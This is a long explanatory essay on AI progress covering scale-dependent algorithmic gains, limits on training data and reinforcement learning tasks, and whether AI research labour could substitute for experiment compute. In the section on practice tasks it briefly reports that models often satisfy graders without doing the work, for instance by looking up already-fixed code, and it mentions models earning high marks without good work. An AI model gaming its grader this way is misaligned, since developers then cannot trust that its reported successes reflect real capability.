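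A second scale-dependent change was in how to divide additional training compute between model size and text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it for a bigger model and relatively little for more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and others found in the Chinchilla paper that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Following the 2020 advice did little harm to small models, but it wasted more and more compute as training runs grew.

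Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla budgeting | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

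The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. A 3,360-fold gain is about 3.5 powers of ten, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 3.1 of those, or 88%. The total gain equals 2.1-fold a year and is smaller than the 2024 study's figure by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small inventions could account for the difference.

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a lab trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using more compute each time but the same algorithm. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM seems to grow 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage widens with scale, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at 2-fold.

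The study's weak point is its extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures assume that the trend holds for another five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so equally careful tuning might shrink the gap. The study also covers only pretraining and nothing after 2023.

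### What happens if training compute stops growing?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that a halt in compute growth would hurt algorithmic progress in two ways. Methods already in use would stop yielding larger gains each year, and new ones would be harder to find, since a method that works very well at large scale can seem mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test. If they are right, some of what looks like invention is a side effect of buying more chips. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give for chips. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the difference as algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier.

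A leading lab whose compute stopped growing would still train at a large scale, so a new method would deliver its large-scale gain immediately. The lab's progress would therefore not fall to the small-scale rate. It would only miss the further growth in that gain from bigger runs.

How much that matters depends on how the lab measures progress. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so efficiency seems to have risen about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of larger runs, the lab should test the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the resulting model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

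The correction here is modest because the two models are only a year apart and compute grew only 3-fold between them. Comparing a Transformer with an LSTM across a decade would require a larger correction, because compute grew far more over that period. Davidson guesses that labs compare successive models every few months, so he expects little distortion in their own figures or in estimates of the returns to research that rely on those figures.

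That answers the measurement problem well, but the size of the correction is still a guess. Labs could settle it by publishing how their newest methods perform at the previous year's scale. Testing whether a lab could have found those methods without its larger runs would be harder.

### How much of it is really better data?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model from China, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are not wildly different. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that changes to the network and training procedure could explain a gain that large, and thinks better data accounts for much of it.

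Estimates of algorithmic efficiency don't separate better data from better algorithms. They measure how much less compute a model needs to reach the same performance, whatever the reason, so a cleaner training set counts as a better algorithm. Early models learned from raw web pages, whereas newer ones learn from heavily filtered text and from synthetic data, which other models generate to teach particular skills. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on practice tasks for post-training.

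*Distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, shows how much compute the right data can save. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't necessarily make new ones possible. An estimate of algorithmic progress that includes distilled models can therefore show faster progress than the leading labs are making at the frontier.

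The evidence that progress came from better data is far from complete. Some studies tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. A 2024 study by Li, Fang and others, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, claims a 10-fold gain in efficiency for its own dataset, DCLM, but most of the older web datasets it compared were within a factor of three of one another, far short of a factor of a million. However, these comparisons involve web text, so they are weak evidence about synthetic data or the tasks used in post-training, where the labs' recent spending has gone.

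Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this more easily than methods that help only at larger scale.

### Frontier models in 2026

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Anthropic's own figures, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. If a stronger Claude model needed less than a fifth of that about a year later, efficiency rose more than 5-fold, although some of the gap may reflect differences between the two companies rather than a year of progress.

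Much of the recent gain came after pretraining. Kaplan compared models' scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, with their *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training begins. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the numbers for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
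| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although an estimate based on pretraining alone would have found almost no progress between them. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Better algorithms explain only part of these gains, because reinforcement learning also takes compute and reasoning models use more compute for each answer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also notes that the AECI scores come from different test configurations.

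Pretraining has improved quickly too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Larger runs, better methods and better data all lower the loss, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects without knowing how much compute was used in training. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, so a better supply of programming data could have an outsized effect. According to Radar Digital, measures of capability did not speed up as much.

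Kaplan's account conflicts with a strong version of Gundlach's, in which algorithms improve only as fast as training runs grow. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data makes that version look even less likely. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause.

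A weaker version of the argument still holds. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 7,700 times the size of the 2023 run in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, so today's labs may be benefiting from methods that work only at such scales. We also can't tell from an upper limit on the size of Claude's training runs how much they grew from one model to the next. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Labs need it for experiments even when the final training run stays the same size. On the evidence so far, a lab can keep making rapid progress for about a year without much larger training runs, but nobody has yet seen what happens when all of a lab's compute stops growing.

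### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most of the work behind these numbers is secret, but a small part is public. The NanoGPT speedrun is an open competition to train a language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The starting point was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, which summarises a METR note, counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. On average, each record cut the previous time by only 4% to 5%.

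METR (2026) sorts the speedrun records by how deep the change was and where the idea came from. Some changes were shallow, such as upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, or halving one setting. Others used existing work from elsewhere. One contributor added Flash Attention 3, code that speeds up part of the Transformer, and another adapted a pattern of connections from a different kind of network. A few ideas were new, including Muon, a method for adjusting the model's weights during training. Some of the speedrun's contributions have since reached frontier-scale models.

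A 31-fold gain in 22 months, with the hardware and target fixed, is about 6.6-fold a year. That seems hard to reconcile with Gundlach's finding of slow progress at small scale. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues' figure for reaching GPT-2's accuracy, a 700-fold gain since 2019, is about 2.5-fold a year.

But the speedrun measures time, and a change can save time without saving any FLOP, as Flash Attention does by making the chips work faster. The competition also began with an old model, so contributors could use improvements that other researchers had already made. The 6.6-fold rate is therefore probably too high as an estimate of algorithmic progress. It does show that many small changes can add up quickly without more chips, which matters if compute growth stalls.

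People did nearly all of this work. As of April 2026, the official history credited only four of the 77 records to AI agents. In July, METR (2026) used the speedrun to test a measure it calls the *expenditure horizon*, which compares how much improvement an AI agent and human researchers produce on the same budget. The budget covers the cost of labour, running the AI and compute for experiments. The horizon is the budget below which the agent produces more improvement and above which people do.

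Humans spend about $2,500 for each 1% speedup in training, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that price, halving the training time would cost roughly $175,000. In METR's earlier tests, agents often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fell behind as budgets grew. An agent can find the easy improvements cheaply and still run out of ideas well before a human team with the same budget.

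## Could a shortage of data hold progress back?

Better data accounts for some of the recent gain in algorithmic efficiency, so progress could slow if good data became scarce. Labs pretrain models mainly on text, most of it written by people, and post-train them mainly on tasks that a computer can grade. The stock of human text is finite, and good gradable tasks are slow and expensive to make.

### How much text a model needs

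Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla paper, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows.

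Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. The formula gives it a loss of 1.937, of which 0.163 comes from the limited amount of text. If the model grows but the text stays fixed, that 0.163 remains, and the loss approaches a floor of 1.853.

| Weights | Loss with 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with 20 tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.937 | 1.937 |
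| 700 billion | 1.891 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 1.871 | 1.752 |
| 70 trillion | 1.861 | 1.722 |
| No limit | 1.853 | 1.690 |

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 7 trillion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes as much compute to train as one with 700 billion weights trained on 14 trillion tokens, but its loss is higher, at 1.871 compared with 1.814. No model trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens could reach a loss of 1.814, however large it was.

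The published constants probably exaggerate the problem. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the constants had made the errors worse. With their corrected constants, 1.4 trillion tokens still leave a permanent penalty, but it is 0.075 instead of 0.163.

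The best model size and the best amount of text grow in proportion to each other, so the text needed grows with the square root of training compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year, text has to grow about 2.2-fold a year. At 20 tokens per weight, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 41 trillion tokens.

Many developers use far more text than this. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 tokens per weight is best only when the aim is the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run afterwards. The smallest Llama 3 model was trained at nearly 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to weights.

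### Forecasts that the text would run out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) is the best-known forecast. It estimates that the web pages search engines can find hold about 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of that is good enough to train on, but models can train on that part several times, so the usable stock comes to about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets were then around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

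Other sources of text would not have delayed a shortage for long. Social media and private messages might have extended the trend by about a year and a half, but using them would have seriously harmed people's privacy. The web also had too few images and videos to prevent a shortage.

By the forecast's reasoning, text would run out when a training run reached about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Grok 4's training run in 2025 used a hundredth of that. If training runs grew 5-fold a year, they would reach the limit in just under three years, which is still 2028. But Anthropic has recently improved its models without the ever-larger runs that the forecast assumed.

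Labs can also get more out of the text they have. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a 2023 study found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, but the gains fade quickly after that. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repeated passes with stronger penalties against memorising and with *ensembling*, training several models separately and pooling their predictions. With unlimited compute, this recipe would need 5.17 times less data than the ordinary one. If the gain carried over to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the floor in the table would fall from 1.853 to about 1.793.

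That condition is very uncertain, because the experiment used 200 million tokens, thousands of times fewer than a leading lab uses. The method also needs more compute and time to make up for the shortage of data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the best way to train on repeated text can require so many sequential steps that it becomes impractical under a deadline.

### Text written by models

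Models can produce as much text as anyone wants. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. That is not far from Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

Training models on other models' output risks *model collapse*. A model's output is slightly less varied than the text it learned from, so if each new model learns from the previous one's output, the text becomes more and more uniform and unrealistic. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes a theoretical result called *strong* model collapse, in which even a small share of synthetic data leaves an error that no amount of further data can remove.

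Experiments with real language models are more encouraging. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, trained on data that was up to half synthetic. Modest shares of synthetic data worked well, larger models tolerated more, and the safe share depended on the task. The two findings are compatible, because a small permanent error hardly matters until the other errors have shrunk to about the same size. Synthetic data could therefore become more of a problem as models improve.

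Synthetic data works best when something other than the model can check it. AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, was trained entirely on synthetic data. If a model writes a thousand proofs and trains on only the ten that pass a check, it gains new information about which proofs are correct. Without the check, it would mostly learn to repeat what it already does. Much of the labs' demand for data has therefore moved from text to tasks whose answers can be checked.

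### Practice tasks and what they cost

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, describe how these tasks work. A *reinforcement learning environment* is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task consists of an instruction and a grader. For example, the instruction might be to fix a bug, and the grader would run tests to check the fix. The model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones.

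A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000 to make, and a very complex one can cost $20,000. The environments cost extra. SemiAnalysis puts a copy of a website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of Slack, the workplace messaging program. Labs pay four or five times the normal price if they want to be the only customer.

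The computing used to train a model on a task can cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at a task and writes 500,000 tokens in each. At $15 per million tokens, this costs $480, and a lab that uses the task in five training runs spends $2,400. They conclude that labs should pay for good tasks, because a bad one wastes all that compute. Their company sells such tasks, and they used the retail price of tokens, so the figure may be high. Even at a tenth of that figure, though, a lab would spend more on compute than on the cheapest tasks.

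The labs could afford many more tasks. In 2025, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. OpenAI's research compute for 2026 was projected to cost about $19 billion.

Quality is harder to buy, because models often find ways to satisfy the grader without doing the work, for instance by looking up later versions of the code in which someone has already fixed the bug. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, so labs want it to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at first, and may drop the task once it succeeds about 70% of the time. Even well-known tasks can be faulty. According to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified found real flaws in 59.4%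 of them, and OpenAI stopped using the benchmark.

People who can write good tasks are also in short supply. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts for the labs, pays them $111 an hour on average. Its chief executive says the labs want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can provide, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. The work gets harder as models improve. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk writes problems that he is sure no model will solve for two years, but ChatGPT solves them in half an hour.

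AI could ease this shortage by writing the tasks itself. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* notes that purchased environments lose value as models improve, because a lab can eventually have a model such as GPT-6 Astra build similar ones. If that works for hard tasks too, the supply of practice tasks will grow with AI capability. The weak point is the grader, because a model may repeat a subtle mistake from writing the test when it takes the test.

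### How much a long task teaches

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares how much information a model can get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model predicts each token and is then trained on the correct one, which provides about 3 bits once the model has learned the basics. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, the only feedback is whether the whole attempt succeeded, which provides at most 1 bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 for an attempt of a million.

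A full bit is available only when the model succeeds half the time. If its chance of success is *p*, the expected information is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At a 1% success rate, the pass/fail result of an attempt provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average. Long, hard tasks are doubly inefficient, because each attempt takes a lot of compute and usually ends in a predictable failure.

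A budget of $1 billion could buy 500,000 tasks. If a model made 64 attempts at each, it would receive at most 32 million bits. By Ord's figures, GPT-4's pretraining offered around 30 trillion bits, about a million times as many.

Yet reinforcement learning has produced some of the largest recent gains, including most of o3's lead over GPT-4o. The AI researcher Beren Millidge at first agreed with Ord and found this success puzzling, but he proposes a way to reconcile it with Ord's argument in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). One likely reason reinforcement learning works, which Ord also mentions, is that some bits are far more useful than others. Knowing whether a proof is correct is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless internet comment. Pretraining has also taught the model most of what it needs, so reinforcement learning may only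 have to show it which of its existing abilities to use.

Ord suggests that reinforcement learning makes models very good at what they practise but doesn't improve much else. If so, the labs would need separate tasks for each kind of work, and the cost of making them would matter a great deal. One of the main uncertainties about data is therefore how much practice on verifiable tasks improves models at other work.

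Ord has also argued that more practice will soon become too expensive. He estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that this estimate is based on little data, and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since the OpenAI models Ord used.

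### Work that a computer cannot grade

Programming was among the first fields to benefit because the checks already existed. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that code can be tested by running it, but no such test exists for a great essay. Human judges are unreliable and tend to prefer longer answers. For work such as slide presentations, data companies hire consultants and designers to write detailed marking schemes, which another model can apply. This is slower and more expensive than running a test, and a model can learn to get high marks without doing good work.

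Computers can check the results of much of AI research. They can measure whether a change makes training faster, for example, and the company Prime Intellect has offered payments for environments based on the NanoGPT speedrun. But judging whether a research direction is promising may take months of follow-up work. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to stop AI from learning to choose what to try, the part of AI research where it is furthest behind, than from getting better at engineering.

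Some data can only be produced by acting in the world. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to learn from real experiments and observations to know more about the world than people do. Scientific instruments already produce enormous amounts of data, but nobody knows how much of it would improve a model's general abilities. Robots collect experience in real time, so getting more of it takes more robots or more time.

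Long projects are the hardest case. Steve Newman, whom Ord quotes, points out that a model training on month-long projects would learn one bit a month. A lab could run thousands of projects at once, but if the model needs to learn from one round before it can benefit from the next, ten rounds would still take ten months. Recordings of people at work are one way round this, because the model can learn from every step, not just the final result. According to 硅星人Pro, a complete recording of a workplace task can sell for about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500).

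### Will data become a bottleneck?

Cunningham and colleagues cite 2025 works by Farboodi, Erdil and Millidge for the view that a lack of high-quality data could hold capabilities back. The argument is that data and compute are complements, so extra compute achieves less and less if the data does not improve with it. Farboodi also argues that economic growth produces data, which is a reason for optimism. A lab with more customers sees more real work, which it can use to improve its models and attract more customers.

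However, Ho and others argued in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that better methods have the same effect as more data. In the Chinchilla formula, such progress multiplies D, the number of training tokens. If better methods tripled the effective amount of text every year, then after three years 1.4 trillion tokens would have the same effect as 38 trillion do now, and the floor on loss would fall from 1.853 to 1.755 without any new text.

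The disagreement depends on where the past gains came from. If models now learn more from each example, the gains can continue with the same data. But if labs mostly found or made better examples, the gains show how much progress depends on data. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, leans towards the second explanation and doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. Epoch AI also thinks better data explains much of the gain in efficiency. Chinchilla's reduction in compute, by a factor of 1.75 to 4, came from using *more* text per weight. GPT-3, from 2020, had used only about 1.7 tokens per weight.

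This weakens the argument from data-augmenting progress, but it doesn't show that a shortage is close. Labs have kept finding better data, and they still spend far less on it than on compute. METR found no data bottleneck when it examined Anthropic in 2026. The more likely problem is that AI will keep improving quickly on work a computer can check, but more slowly on work that has to be checked by experts or against real events.

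### Learning from fewer examples and on the job

People need far less data than AI does. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's driverless cars, which had logged millions of hours by 2025 and were still learning to handle motorways and snow. The comparison leaves out the sixteen years the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move. Even so, the gap in driving hours is at least 10,000-fold, which suggests that much better ways of learning are possible.

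An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would make most of the data shortages described in this section far less serious. A few dozen expert examples could replace thousands of graded tasks, and a field with only a hundred well-documented projects would have enough data to learn from. If researchers discovered how to make AI learn this efficiently, progress could jump in the areas where it had been slowest.

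Learning on the job would change both the supply of data and the need for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the launch of GPT-5 that general intelligence will arrive when AI can learn continuously. A new employee becomes useful partly by remembering corrections and seeing how earlier decisions turned out. If AI could do the same, and its copies could combine what they learned, 1,300 AI researchers would together gain 1,300 years of experience in a year. The compute used to run them would then also produce training data as they worked.

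Nobody has shown that thousands of copies of an AI system could merge their experience without losing or corrupting some of it. Faster learning would also do little to shorten the wait for results. Ten thousand copies that started two-year projects on the same day would still have to wait two years to find out which ones had worked.

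## Can more research labour make up for limited experiment compute?

A lab with enough chips might one day run a million AI researchers, but they would all have to test their ideas on the same hardware. Suppose 1,000 researchers share 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 each. If the lab adds AI researchers until it has a million researchers in total but adds no chips for experiments, each gets a tenth of a chip, or one chip for 2.4 hours a day.

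Limited experiment compute is one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI researchers could greatly speed up progress without more chips. Nobody can reliably predict which changes to a model will work, so researchers have to test them, which takes compute. Better planning gets more out of each chip, but only until the experiments are about as good as they can be. After that, progress would slow again, because the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more experiments. On this view, a million AI researchers might achieve little more than a thousand would.

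Labs' spending shows how much they rely on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, with final runs taking 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

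Some of the rest paid for synthetic data and for models that the companies never released, rather than for experiments in the narrow sense. The figures are also in dollars, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or while someone fixes a bug, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Even so, all three companies spent several times as much on working out what to build as on building it. A much larger workforce might need less compute for each discovery, but budgets alone can't show how much less.

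### A formula for the trade-off

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a *constant-elasticity production function*:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. Each is a multiple of its present level, so all three equal 1 today. The weight a measures how much progress currently depends on compute. If a is 0.5, a 1% increase in either compute or labour raises the pace by about 0.5%.

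The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the formula is a simple weighted average, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a). More labour always helps, but with a at 0.5, it takes four times the labour to double the pace. If ρ is negative, the inputs are *complements*, and adding more of one helps less and less unless the other also grows.

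A negative ρ also caps the pace. When ρ is −0.4, for example, L^ρ equals 1/L^0.4, which shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, the sum inside the brackets then approaches a, so the pace can never rise above a^(1/ρ). If a is 0.5, the cap is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's pace.

| Research labour, compared with today | Pace at ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
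|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

Increasing research labour from a thousand to a million times today's level raises the pace of progress by only 15% if ρ = −0.4, but sixfold if ρ = −0.1.

The table gives compute and labour equal weight, but labs' budgets suggest that compute deserves more. Cunningham and colleagues explain that an input's share of spending equals its elasticity if a lab divides its budget as productively as possible. Epoch AI's figures show that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Even if all of that went to research, compute would still make up nearly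 60% of research spending. Raising compute's weight, a, from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 13 at ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 3.6 at ρ = −0.4.

### Why the ceiling may be high

Researchers at Epoch AI used a ρ of −0.4, from a 2014 study of American manufacturing, to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop an acceleration driven by software alone. Davidson responds to them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, and he doubts that any of them is very informative about AI research.

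These studies typically compare cases whose ratios of labour to capital differ by about a factor of two. AI could change the ratio by a factor of thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Studies that cover longer periods tend to find that labour and capital can replace each other more easily, perhaps because firms need time to invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Firms can take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

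The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster a lab would progress if all its employees were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Under a ρ of −0.4, even unlimited labour would speed up progress only about sixfold. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that worker quality has an important effect that the number of workers doesn't capture.

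Better researchers could save compute in ways that have no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. They could test ideas on smaller models, stop failing runs early, design each experiment to answer more questions, and write code that uses the chips more efficiently. Some improvements, such as better software around a finished model, hardly need large experiments. The formula treats research as a single process that needs both labour and compute, but a lab can switch to whichever kind needs the least compute.

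Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability without any new chips. This doubles K in the formula, and therefore the ceiling, which is a^(1/ρ) multiplied by K.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* questioned whether software progress would greatly reduce the compute that experiments need. Suppose researchers learn most from experiments close in size to the lab's leading models. If the lab uses each efficiency gain to build a more capable model with the same compute, even a test at 1% of that model's size needs as much compute as before. The lab could avoid this by holding its leading models at a fixed level of ability for a while and using the compute it saves to run more experiments. But it would then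 learn mostly about models at that level, and some of the lessons might not apply to more capable ones.

Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are so important. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of near-frontier size. He argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed if these experiments were the bottleneck, and it didn't. But the number of experiments each lab can run may matter more than the world total. A lab that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size if it has another $50 million. Individual labs may have kept up their number of experiments by raising more money, which would not help them if the supply of chips stopped growing.

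Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. His range for ρ depends heavily on his view of how high the ceiling is, which is what the two sides disagree about. He judges a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help.

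He also expects a shortage of compute to matter little until labour has grown by several powers of ten. In the table, however, a thousand times today's labour gives a pace 10 times today's at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0, so the shortage would already have removed two-thirds of the possible speed-up. Even at the tenfold pace, a lab would make ten years of algorithmic progress in one.

### What the growth since 2012 implies

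Critics of the formula also point to history. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight powers of ten between 2012 and 2025, while the number of people doing frontier research grew by three or four powers of ten. They argue that if the two inputs were strong complements, a shortage of labour would by now have made extra compute nearly useless.

Suppose that compute and labour mattered equally in 2012, and that compute has since grown 100-million-fold and labour 10,000-fold. With ρ at −0.4, doubling a lab's compute today would speed up its progress by only about 1.5%. Labs would be wasting most of their research budgets, and their researchers would have little reason to keep asking for more chips. The formula can still fit the facts if compute was a far tighter bottleneck than labour in 2012, but it would be quite a coincidence if the gap was just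 large enough for the two to be roughly in balance now.

The argument is much weaker if K counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The leading models have grown about as fast as the labs' compute, or faster, so the number of such experiments has not risen sharply. On this measure, labour has grown somewhat relative to experiments, which is consistent with researchers complaining about a shortage of chips even though hiring more researchers still helps.

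A thought experiment also casts doubt on this version. A lab with OpenAI's chips but staff who think ten times as slowly would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps nearly ten times as slowly. If speeding its staff up to the human pace would help that much, it would be strange if a further tenfold speed-up hardly helped. A defender of the ceiling can answer that the slow lab would have more chips than it could use, whereas real labs are short of them. But even the slow lab could probably use the extra chips, for instance by testing every idea at full size or letting a program search through thousands of designs. Compute and labour therefore seem able to replace each other at least to some extent.

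### Opposite answers from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for compute at AI labs. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one lab in one year. They then looked at how the labs' use of compute and staff changed as prices changed.

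The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. It equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and there is no ceiling on the progress a lab can make by adding labour alone, but there is a ceiling if σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative.

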